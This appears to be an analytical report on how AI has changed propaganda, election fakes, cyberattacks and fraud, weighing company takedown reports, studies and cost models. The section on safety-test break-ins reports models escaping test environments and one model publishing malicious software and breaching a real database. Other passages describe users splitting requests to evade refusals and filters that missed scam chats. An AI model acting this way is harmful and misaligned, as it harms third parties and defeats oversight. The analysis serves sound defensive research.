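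The same operators also used tactics that did not need many readers. They described filing false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended, impersonating American immigration officials to intimidate one critic, and spreading a fake obituary of another. They reported that some targets lost followers, posted less or gave up. OpenAI could not confirm all of this, but found that X had restricted the account of one dissident named in the reports. Such tactics may only need to reach one person or one platform's complaints system, so the difficulty of finding an audience offers little protection against them.

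### A Russian-backed site before and after AI

Takedown reports rarely include a period without AI for comparison. *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign*, a 2025 study co-authored by Linvill, compared articles that a site with ties to Russia published before and after it adopted AI. It also used a survey experiment to test whether readers found the later articles less persuasive.

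The site's output grew with no loss of persuasiveness, which is evidence that cheaper writing makes a difference. AI evidently relieved a shortage of content at the site. A before-and-after comparison can mislead if something else changed at the same time, such as the site's budget or its instructions from above, but the result agrees with the cost estimates for content.

The study leaves the distribution question open, because output and persuasiveness are not the same as readership. In an invented example, a site has 5,000 readers who each read two articles, and it doubles its output from 10 articles a day to 20. If the readers stay the same, they still read 10,000 articles in total, and the extra articles only compete with the others for their attention. If the wider range of subjects brings in 1,000 new readers through search engines or links, the total rises to 12,000. The study's findings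 fit either case. Traffic data from before and after the change would help distinguish between them.

### The 2024 elections

Many people predicted that deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) would disrupt elections in 2024. In a review for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in the magazine *WIRED*'s database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. In 39 of them, nobody meant to deceive. These included satire, chatbots that gave wrong answers, and a candidate with laryngitis who used a cloned voice to speak to voters. Of the 22 cases in which candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 seemed to be attempts to improve ordinary campaign material.

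Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that, in each of the 39 deceptive cases, hiring an actor, a video editor or somebody good with Photoshop instead of using AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. A human impersonator could have recorded the call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. The News Literacy Project, an American education nonprofit, found simple edits seven times as often as AI fakes in misinformation about the US election, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one.

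This is good evidence that most of the known fakes did not require AI, but weaker evidence that AI had no effect on how many people made them. Someone who would not pay a voice actor $300 might still make a fake for free, so AI could have increased the number of fakes even if each one could have been made cheaply without it. The review also did not measure how many votes any of the fakes changed.

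The database includes only cases that people noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that 78 is surprisingly few and that many cases may be missing, although a similar list by the German Marshall Fund had only 133 entries over a longer period. Journalists may be more likely to notice a fake video of a candidate than a thousand fluent comments from fake accounts, and a count of deepfakes would leave out the comments.

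Meta's own figures are consistent with the database. In *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, Meta (2024) reported that AI content about elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the major elections. It also found that covert operations had made only incremental gains from generative AI, and that it could still remove them because it looks at accounts' behaviour as well as their posts. Like OpenAI, Meta has an interest in reassuring people, and its fact-checkers could count only the AI material they recognised.

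### Paid advertising in the 2026 midterms

AI-made political material was common by the US midterm elections of November 2026, and much of it came openly from campaigns. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, 2026) cites a count by the journalism institute Poynter that puts spending at over 3,000 times the 2024 level, which implies a 2024 total of at most about $62,000. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party paid for about 90% of the 2026 advertisements.

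Campaigns spent the $187 million on promoting the advertisements, so even those that could make a video cheaply with AI still paid heavily to show it to voters. This fits the claim that distribution costs more than content. It does not show that AI made the advertisements more influential, since the campaigns might have spent the same money showing conventional ones. Not all of the advertisements were misuse. Some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, while one advertisement showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue the candidate never gave.

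Legitimate campaigns can openly buy the audience that most of the covert operations failed to reach. They don't need fake accounts or an unsuspecting editor, and platforms have much less reason to remove them. A deceptive advertisement with a large budget therefore starts with the reach that the operators of "No Bell" and "Trolling Stone" lacked. Viewers may also not know that an advertisement was made with AI. Fortune (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that by October 11 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it.

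## Records of AI in cyberattacks, set against test scores

Someone attacking a computer network may lack the skill to break in, a way into the network, the time to work through many targets, or a means of profiting from what they steal, but unlike a propagandist, they don't need an audience. Tests of AI models mostly measure skill. Evidence on the other limits comes from AI companies, security firms and governments that investigated real attacks, and it shares most of the weaknesses of takedown reports. But investigators can often check whether a break-in succeeded, whereas they can rarely tell whether propaganda changed anyone's mind.

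### What a test score leaves out

Developers usually test a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which it must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The scores measure only capability. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend that risk assessments also consider adoption by attackers and likely damage.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda tried their approach on a simple hazard, an attacker who asks a chatbot for technical help. They put 100 neutrally worded questions to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models answered at least 90% of the questions but got only 33% to 55% right. Even when the researchers stated the malicious purpose openly, the models complied 64% to 81% of the time. Despite the high compliance rates, the researchers rated the risk as moderate, because such a chatbot helped people learn known methods faster but neither let one attacker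 handle many more victims nor enabled a complete beginner to carry out an attack.

The ratings for adoption and impact are judgements that careful people could disagree about. The questions also left out how to get into a network, the step that matters most for whether skill can replace access. Lukošiūtė and Swanda mentioned developments that would raise their rating, including a much more accurate open-weight model without safety training and widely available tools that automate the later stages of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

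*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) examines which difficult stages of a cyberattack AI makes easier. The Google DeepMind team studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents, and chose seven typical kinds of attack. They used incident timelines and experts' estimates to find the stages that require the most time, effort or knowledge, and then tested whether a model could reduce those requirements. They propose tracking these requirements for a set of attacks, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

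Gemini 2.0 Flash, tested in early 2025, solved 11 of 50 exercises, including 1 of the 12 hardest. It succeeded at 40% of the exercises on avoiding detection and about 6% of those on exploiting flaws. These scores are now out of date, but the difference between the two rates shows why the overall score of 22% is hard to interpret. Its meaning depends on which of the two stages was holding attackers back. The published results are success rates, so they do not show how much money or labour a real attacker would save.

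### One campaign, assessed both ways

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a good case for comparing the two frameworks. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. Amazon's investigators think the attacker was a person or small group with low to medium skill who wanted money. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services for planning and programming. The devices had weak passwords, and the investigators saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a software flaw to get into them.

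The attacker left plans and notes on a publicly accessible server, so the investigators could read about failures as well as successes. When owners had patched their systems or protected them well, the attacker usually failed and looked for an easier victim.

| Framework | Question | Answer for this campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Lukošiūtė and Swanda | Can the model do the task? | Yes for simple, repeated steps, but rarely against well-protected systems |
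| | Will attackers adopt it? | Very likely, since it saves labour, needs little skill and allows many targets at once |
| | How much harm could they do? | Some harm to a very large number of victims, using familiar methods |
| Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues | Which costly stages got cheaper? | Finding victims, writing programs and planning |
| | Which stayed expensive? | Getting past patched or well-protected systems |

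Lukošiūtė and Swanda would probably rate this above the chatbot in their case study, because the attacker handled hundreds of victims. The DeepMind team would call it mainly "throughput uplift", their term for more and faster attacks, and would advise defenders to focus on the stage where the attacker kept failing. On either reading, AI provided labour that the attacker lacked, and the attacker got in because the owners had poor security.

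Neither framework can show what the same attacker would have managed without AI. AWS believes the campaign would once have needed a larger and more skilled team, which is plausible but an expert's opinion rather than a comparison. The investigators found preparations that often come before ransomware but did not report that the attacker had collected any money.

### From faster routines to automated attacks

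In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The NCSC expected AI to increase the number of attacks, mainly by improving existing methods. It thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 because skilled people would still have to take part.

In October 2025 OpenAI described three groups of accounts that had used ChatGPT for hacking, and found no sign that the model had given any of them abilities they could not have got from public sources. One Chinese-language group mostly wanted to write phishing messages and fix its programs faster. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so users asked for harmless-looking pieces of code that they could assemble elsewhere. OpenAI could not see what they did with the pieces, so its finding is stronger evidence of what the model supplied than of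 what the attackers achieved.

A month later, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them. Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

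At that ratio, one person could approve roughly two dozen such sequences running at once. Time was therefore no longer a serious limit for this group, yet most of the 30 targets seem to have kept the group out. Limited capability may be part of the reason, since Claude sometimes invented results or reported passwords that did not work, and people had to check its findings. Anthropic also banned the accounts over ten days as it investigated, so the group might have broken into more organisations if Anthropic had not noticed it.

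By 2026 other attackers were working in a similar way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. None of them involved hacking with Anthropic's strongest models. The table lists the main campaigns alongside one government's figures, which come from The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).

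| Attacker or country | Source | Targets | Known successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state group, 2025 | Anthropic | About 30 organisations | A handful |
| Russian-speaking criminal, early 2026 | AWS | Unknown | Over 600 devices |
| French-speaking political activist, spring 2026 | Anthropic | 42 organisations | At least 14 |
| Chinese-speaking group, 2026 | Anthropic | About 50 organisations | At least 3 |
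| Attacks using AI agents in Switzerland | The Hacker News | 5 attacks | 4, of which 2 hit critical infrastructure |

The activist's success rate of one in three is striking for somebody apparently working alone. The rates aren't closely comparable, however, because the attackers chose different kinds of victims. Failed attacks are also less likely to be noticed than successful ones, which may explain why four of the five Swiss attacks succeeded. Nobody has published success rates for similar attackers without AI.

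Incident counts have the same problem, but the rise is large. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists published reports of attacks in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI carried out at least part of the attack itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

Some of the growth in the total comes from investigators looking harder for AI. This closer scrutiny explains the change in the last column less well, because investigators in 2024 would have had good reason to publicise an attack that an AI had carried out. The database's operators rate AI use as confirmed in about half of the cases since 2023.

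*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account for risk by combining the user's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Most users still wanted help with preparation. For example, 69% used Claude to develop tools, while only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

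The users' own technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their risk score, accounting for about 8% of its variation. This fits the idea that AI has made personal skill less of a limit. But the score measures how worrying an account looks, and was not designed to predict whether an attack would succeed. Guru and colleagues also note that better detection may explain part of the rise over the year.

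The latest official assessments describe more attacks but few new methods. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a clear increase in such attacks since September 2026. The agency said attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses, with tools that gave them nothing beyond what a typical attacker already has. It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking software used with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This is close to the situation that Lukošiūtė and Swanda had said would raise their estimate of the risk.

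*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google's investigators found an AI system that had exploited flaws with no human input, though fixes for those flaws already existed. The NCSC's 2025 forecast may still be right, because it concerned advanced attacks, but simpler attacks are already being automated.

### Break-ins during safety tests

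Some of the clearest evidence of AI models' hacking skill comes from accidents. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag exercises. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had announced that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident of its own. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

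In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a real security company's database. It was running without human guidance or the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models. The model therefore already had the skill needed for some real break-ins, and an attacker would have needed only access to an unrestricted version and a connection to the target.

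The incident also shows how an ordinary obstacle can slow a capable model. Mythos 5 needed an email account, which required a phone number, and it could not find the money to pay for a number. This delayed the model, but it eventually found another way to get an account.

### When finding a flaw creates a way in

Capability may limit cyberattacks more than propaganda, because an attacker who finds an unknown flaw may need no other way in. A flaw in a widely used program may let the attacker into every organisation that runs it. For this reason, the NCSC forecast that the most important effect of AI on hacking would probably be in the discovery and exploitation of flaws.

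By 2026 models had become very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Guru and colleagues say Claude Mythos Preview is close to the most skilled human researchers at this. CSA Singapore warned in its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the newest models could reportedly cut the work from months to hours.

Attackers were using weaker models for the same purpose. The Chinese-speaking group in Anthropic's account, which included two undergraduates, ran a research programme that kept going while its members were away and turned up more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month. The French-speaking activist used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented flaw and got into at least four websites without a valid password. This is the best single piece of evidence that a model's skill can replace access, because the activist had no other way into those sites.

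Attacks that use newly found flaws are still unusual. Anthropic says that none of the operations it described depended on a wholly new technique, and that most of the attacks used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and other familiar weaknesses. The Chinese-speaking group confirmed several of the flaws it found in its own laboratory and tried to break into government organisations that used the affected products, but Anthropic does not say how many of these attempts succeeded. Finding a flaw in a laboratory copy is easier than using it against a live system whose owner may notice.

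Flaws were not scarce before AI either. Attackers have only ever used a small share of public flaws, partly because many are hard to exploit or are in products that few valuable targets use. Another hundred known flaws would make little difference to a criminal who already has more than they have time to use. A flaw that nobody else knows about is much more useful, because the target cannot have patched it.

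### The race between attack and repair

Once a software company publishes a fix, the attacker is competing with the owners who install it. A simple model shows when extra speed helps:

machines still exposed = N × 2^(−t/h)

N is the number of vulnerable machines when the fix comes out, t is the number of days the attacker needs to prepare, and h is the number of days owners take to patch half of the machines that are still vulnerable. The table uses invented numbers, with 10,000 machines at the start.

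| How fast owners patch | Attack ready after 90 days | After 5 days | After 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half every 20 days | 440 | 8,400 | 9,900 |
| Half every 2 days | 0 | 1,800 | 9,200 |

When owners patch slowly, cutting the attacker's preparation time from 90 days to 5 exposes 19 times as many machines, but cutting it again from 5 days to 6 hours adds only 18%. The second cut is more relevant to flaws that are already public, because the NCSC said in May 2025 that attackers were already exploiting them within days. When owners patch quickly, the second cut exposes five times as many machines. A faster model therefore removes much of the protection that organisations got from patching promptly, while those that patch slowly were already exposed.

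Attackers still have to find exposed machines and work through them, and AI has reduced that work too. There were always more poorly protected networks than criminals had time to break into, so the time saved probably explains how incidents could rise so much in 2026 without attackers using new weaknesses.

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, but somebody then has to install a fix for each one. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the NCSC has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" and warned that some old technology may no longer be usable if its owners cannot secure it. NCSC New Zealand advises in *Frontier AI* (2026) that effective security controls remain the best defence as AI uncovers more flaws. The attacker's own notes in the AWS case record failures that support this advice, at least against an attacker of modest skill using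 the models of early 2026. These failures are weaker evidence about what a stronger model could do against the same defences.

### Turning a break-in into money

Criminals who steal data still have to sell it or persuade the victim to pay for its return. Anthropic found that people chose the targets, reviewed the results and handled the profits, even in operations where AI did nearly everything else. It concludes that AI has reduced attackers' costs but largely hasn't changed how much they can make from each victim.

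Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a criminal used to spend 100 hours on a break-in and 30 hours on the extortion that followed. Some of the breaches in Anthropic's cases took only two to three hours, so the example assumes three hours with AI. In 1,000 hours of work, the criminal can extort:

without AI: 1,000 / (100 + 30) ≈ 8 victims

with AI: 1,000 / (3 + 30) ≈ 30 victims

with instant break-ins: 1,000 / (0 + 30) ≈ 33 victims

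The first improvement nearly quadruples the number of victims. After that, even a perfect hacking model would add only about 10%, because the criminal spends nearly all their time on extortion. Better models would help further only if they could also negotiate, collect payment, or pick out the victims most likely to pay.

Criminals can get round part of this limit by attacking a company that holds other companies' data. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of the work. One negotiation with the provider could cover the data of all of these roughly 200 organisations. In a separate case, a Russian-speaking attacker took about 26 gigabytes from a single victim and hoped to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it, through extortion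 or a sale. Anthropic reports this asking price but no payment, so the figure is not evidence of what the data earned.

The labour of collecting a ransom does not protect the victims of spies or of the activist, because neither needs payment. The comparable obstacle for spies was reading what they had stolen, and AI now does much of that work. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. A Russian espionage operation that Anthropic exposed in 2026 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of material. The activist published stolen personal details so that anyone could look up people linked to a political movement by name.

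## Scam economics: contacts, labour and payment

Fraudsters pay to contact people, spend time answering those who respond, and have to move the money where the victim cannot recover it. Researchers have measured how much money and time some of these steps take, so it is easier to see what AI has changed in fraud than in propaganda.

### What it costs to reach a buyer

In 2008 the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers, was sending out huge numbers of emails advertising an online pharmacy. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, infiltrated the network and altered some of the links, so that anyone who clicked arrived at a harmless copy of the pharmacy's website. The copy recorded how many visitors tried to buy something but took no payment. The results over 26 days were:

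emails sent: almost 350 million

visitors to the site: about 10,500

attempted purchases: 28

That is one sale for every 12.5 million emails. The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88.

Most of the emails probably never reached a reader. The researchers added their own test accounts to the mailing lists, and about one pharmacy email in 15,000 got into a Gmail inbox and none into a Hotmail inbox. Many smaller email providers, however, seemed to have no effective filter.

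Hiring someone else to send spam cost a little under $80 per million emails, so sending 350 million would have cost more than $25,000. If the pharmacy took about half of each sale, as Kanich and colleagues assume, the spammers would have broken even only if hired delivery cost a twentieth as much. The researchers suspect that the campaign was profitable only because the spammers ran the botnet themselves. Better writing could also have covered the cost of hired delivery if it had made recipients 20 times as likely to buy. That would still be only one sale per 625,000 emails, which is not obviously impossible, but better writing could not have persuaded anyone who never saw the email.

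The researchers warn strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns. All but one of the purchases were for male-enhancement products, and people may respond quite differently to a message that seems to come from their bank.

Spam is cheap because spammers spend no time on individual recipients. *Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (Roitzsch, 2010), a set of slides on an earlier paper by the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, compares spam with a scam that takes time for each target. The Storm spam campaign earned roughly $2,800 from 28 sales. At the minimum wage, that would pay for one hour of work on each of just 386 people, so the scammer would have to succeed with one person in 14 to match the spammers' sales.

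A language model changes this comparison a great deal. Musser's upper figure for the cost of a propaganda post is 2.5 cents. If a message written for one person costs the same, $2,800 pays for 112,000 messages, and only one recipient in 4,000 has to buy. This calculation leaves out the cost of delivering the messages and researching the recipients, so the real advantage is smaller.

### What it costs to answer a reply

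Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, points out that the first email costs a scammer almost nothing. The expense begins when people reply, because somebody then has to correspond with them, and most will realise that it is a scam and drop out. Answering everyone who replies is profitable only if

d > C / (G + C)

where d is the share of repliers who will eventually pay, G is the scammer's net gain from each person who pays, and C is the cost of a conversation. If one replier in 100 will pay, each victim has to bring in 99 times the cost of a wasted conversation.

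Herley's condition explains the deliberately unconvincing messages that Kapoor and Narayanan mention. In one online collection of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the promised fortune, even though many people associate the country with this kind of fraud.

The condition also shows how cheap AI conversation could increase fraud. Suppose 10,000 people reply to a scam and 50 of them (0.5%) would pay $2,000 each. The figures in the table are all invented.

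| | A person answers | A model answers | A cheaper model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per conversation | $20 | $2 | $0.20 |
| Share of repliers who must pay for the scammer to break even | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Money taken from victims | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of 10,000 conversations | $200,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Scammer's profit | –$100,000 | $80,000 | $98,000 |

The scam loses money if people have to write the replies, so a sensible scammer gives it up and the 50 potential victims keep their savings. If a model can write the replies for $2 per conversation, the scam goes ahead and the victims lose $100,000, even though the scammer contacts no more people than before. This example shows that capability can increase harm while reach stays the same.

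Cutting the cost of handling a reply from $2 to 20 cents raises the scammer's profit slightly but produces no new victims, because the scam already catches everyone who replies and would pay. From then on, the number of replies limits the scam, unless the model also persuades people who would otherwise have dropped out. But cheaper conversation also gives the scammer a reason to buy more replies. Each reply lost the scammer $10 on average when a person answered it but earns $8 with the $2 model, so advertising that brings in another reply for $5 is now worth buying. A more capable model can therefore lead to a scam reaching more people, provided that someone will sell the scammer access to them.

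Some of Herley's assumptions make the danger look larger than it may be. The model has a single attacker, but every scammer could use the same cheap AI, and they would compete for the same 50 people. Herley also counts people as worth attacking only if the scammer can extract their money. A criminal who steals a bank password but can't make an irreversible transfer gains nothing. If banks block more payments, d falls, and cheaper conversation does not raise it.

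When conversations are expensive, scammers have to guess who is worth pursuing, and a fall in d, the share of viable targets, can cause a much larger fall in the number of victims. In some of Herley's calculations, a tenfold drop in d reduced the number of victims a thousandfold. Herley therefore suggests flooding scammers with decoys, as some volunteers already do by luring them into pointless correspondence. That defence would be much weaker against a scammer whose model answers each decoy for a few cents.

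### Labour in the scam compounds

Whether AI has reduced the cost of conversation depends on what scammers paid for it before. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer spends weeks or months befriending someone online and then persuades them to invest in a fake cryptocurrency scheme. Between 2022 and 2025 the researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in these scams, mainly in compounds in Southeast Asia. Most were survivors of human trafficking whom criminal syndicates had forced to write to victims. The others included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

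In one scam division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% made first contact with victims or built trust with them, almost entirely by text. The other 13% ran the operation, took victims' money, laundered it and looked after the technology.

The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to translate messages, make their writing sound more fluent or refined, and draft replies to victims' latest messages. Fewer than 35% described experiments with automation, such as one worker using a model to keep several conversations going at once. Nobody described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end.

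Insiders said cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model through its developer's API. In Herley's terms, C was already low because the syndicates did not pay a fair wage. AI may therefore make more difference to a small gang that has to pay its staff than to a large compound that enslaves them. Gressel and colleagues expect the compounds to automate as models get cheaper and as police raids make it riskier to keep hundreds of workers in one building. This seems likely, and the interviews may understate how much the compounds already automate.

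In February 2026, OpenAI described a partly automated scam that its investigators called "Date Bait" and traced to Cambodia. The scammers ran a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted anyone who followed a link from the agency's advertisements. The conversation then moved to Telegram, where human operators using ChatGPT worked alongside an automated system. Finally, a "mentor" pressed the target to pay for a series of invented tasks. The scammers also used ChatGPT to analyse their accounts, keep track of each victim, and translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff.

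In another case, "False Witness", scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money people had lost to earlier scams. They ran at least six fake law firms and a website impersonating the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime. They generated false documents, such as a bar association membership card, but most often they used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their targets.

Translation is the best-documented change that AI has made to fraud. Both of OpenAI's cases involved it, and workers in the compounds used it to write to victims in languages including Arabic, Spanish and French. It saves labour and lets an office target people whose language none of its staff can write. Machine translation existed before ChatGPT, however, and nobody has measured how many more victims better translation brought in.

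The 87% figure is the share of staff in a single division who do conversation work, measured by headcount rather than hours or money. It does not predict how much fraud could grow. Suppose the 300-person division replaced all 261 of its conversation workers with AI. If the other 39 people were already fully occupied, the division would cut its costs but could not handle more victims. If it retrained the 261 to do the other jobs as well as the 39 do, it could handle between seven and eight times as many victims, assuming it could find them. The true effect would probably fall between these extremes.

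### Trials of AI phishing and romance scams

A model that is cheaper than a person is useful to a scammer only if it works about as well. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested this with phishing emails tailored to their recipients. The researchers divided 101 participants into four groups and counted how many clicked on a link.

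| Who wrote the email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Control group, generic phishing | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI, with a person able to correct it | 56% |

The AI emails did no better than those by human experts, so the advantage for a criminal is cost. Someone who could previously afford only generic phishing could now send emails of expert quality, which in this trial drew more than four times as many clicks. Having a person check the AI's work added almost nothing. But the trial averaged only about 25 people per group, so it could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between the experts and the AI.

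A click is also not yet a loss, since the victim still has to hand over a password or money. Similar studies are small too. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), for example, is a pilot study of text messages with 25 targets.

Gressel and colleagues tested a slower form of deception, carried out over a week. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to spend at least 15 minutes a day writing to each of two partners, one a person and the other an AI posing as a person. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. Ten participants (about 46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. Participants also reported more trust in the AI and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

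One participant described the AI as a very good listener. A trafficked worker holding dozens of conversations at once would find it hard to be patient and attentive, so AI may improve the quality of this work as well as reduce its price.

The trial is stronger evidence that AI can do the job than that it outperforms real scammers. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and the researchers acknowledge that workers in the compounds have far more practice and much stronger reasons to succeed. The two partners also recommended different apps for different reasons, so the apps could account for some of the gap. Counting the ten people who dropped out as refusals lowers the rates to 31% and 13%.

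As in the persuasion experiments, the audience was supplied, since the volunteers had agreed to keep talking. A real scammer first has to find someone who will answer a stranger, and many people stop replying within a week. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than handing over one's savings. The trial therefore covers the part of the scam that employs the most people, but not the first contact or the payment.

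Developers' safeguards did little to prevent this use. The researchers ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used content filters, and the filters flagged none of them. Most of the messages are friendly and harmless on their own, so a filter for dangerous content has little to detect.

### Buying an audience through advertising

OpenAI calls the distribution network "an essential component" of scams and judges that how a scam contacts people plays a significant role in its success, regardless of how much AI the scammers use. It says that targeted social media advertisements seem to have been a key driver of engagement in "Date Bait". This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, because OpenAI had no similar scam without advertisements to compare with and says its evidence is too fragmentary for reliable comparisons.

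Internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, indicate how much scammers spend on advertising. Reuters reported on them in late 2025, in articles collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Late in 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It estimated that it showed users 15 billion advertisements a day with clear signs of fraud and earned about $7 billion a year from them. In May 2025, its safety staff estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States.

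Meta disputes what these documents suggest. A spokesman told Reuters that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but did not provide a corrected figure. The company also said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

Two of the estimates make it possible to work out roughly what scammers pay to be seen:

15 billion advertisements a day × 365 ≈ 5.5 trillion a year

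$7 billion / 5.5 trillion ≈ $0.0013 per showing, or $1,300 per million

A scammer would therefore pay about $1,300 to show an advertisement a million times. Writing the advertisement would cost only about $44, even if it took 100 times as much work as the human-written posts in Musser's estimates. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument lacked such prices, and for advertisements these figures support it, because writing was already such a small part of the cost that making it cheaper hardly matters.

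The same calculation shows that a scammer with money can reach many people. Each showing costs only a tenth of a cent, and Meta's rules let many suspected scammers keep buying ads. According to the documents, the company banned an advertiser only when its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. It charged other suspected scammers higher rates, which Meta says was meant to make them less competitive in its ad auctions. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it.

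Meta's enforcement provides some evidence of what happens when this supply shrinks. In 2024 about 19% of its revenue from Chinese advertisers came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. AI models kept improving throughout, but the share fell and rose with enforcement. Meta says that it always intended the team to be temporary and that it has blocked or removed 46 million advertisements from its Chinese partners in 18 months. The percentages measure Meta's sales of banned advertising, not victims' losses, so scammers may have made up for some of the lost advertising elsewhere.

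Meta also estimated that its users encountered 22 billion scam attempts a day that involved no paid advertising, such as fake dating profiles and fraudulent listings. Scammers need accounts for these, and Gressel and colleagues report that they often pay $70 to $100 for the identity documents behind a profile. A copy of a fake investment website costs a little over $200, and scammers can use it on any number of victims. Evidently, software was not limiting these scammers even before they used AI.

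AI can write many different opening messages, and some of the compounds were testing this in 2025. But a scammer still has to buy the advertisement or control the account that sends the message. A stolen account can also give the scammer the trust of people who know its owner, which good writing cannot. Reuters describes a case in which someone took over the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter and used it to promote a cryptocurrency investment. A former colleague lost C$40,000 because he thought he was dealing with a friend. At least four other military colleagues also lost money before Meta closed the account, more than a month after the recruiter first reported it.

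### Collecting the money

The last step, taking the money, has changed least. All the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed stressed that ordinary workers hand the victim over to senior staff at this point. The syndicates consider this stage too valuable to risk on a beginner or a machine, since one clumsy message could waste weeks of preparation. The researchers expect people to keep doing it even if AI takes over the earlier conversation. That forecast may be too confident, because it rests on what scammers thought of the models available by 2025, and "Date Bait" already used ChatGPT to write some of the messages that pressed victims for payment.

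Scammers who persuade someone to pay still have to collect the money. They need bank accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and people to launder the proceeds, none of which a fluent chatbot supplies. In some scams, they also have to send a courier to each victim to collect cash or gold. The FBI received about 725 complaints about such scams in 2025, with total losses of $311.8 million, or about $430,000 per complaint.

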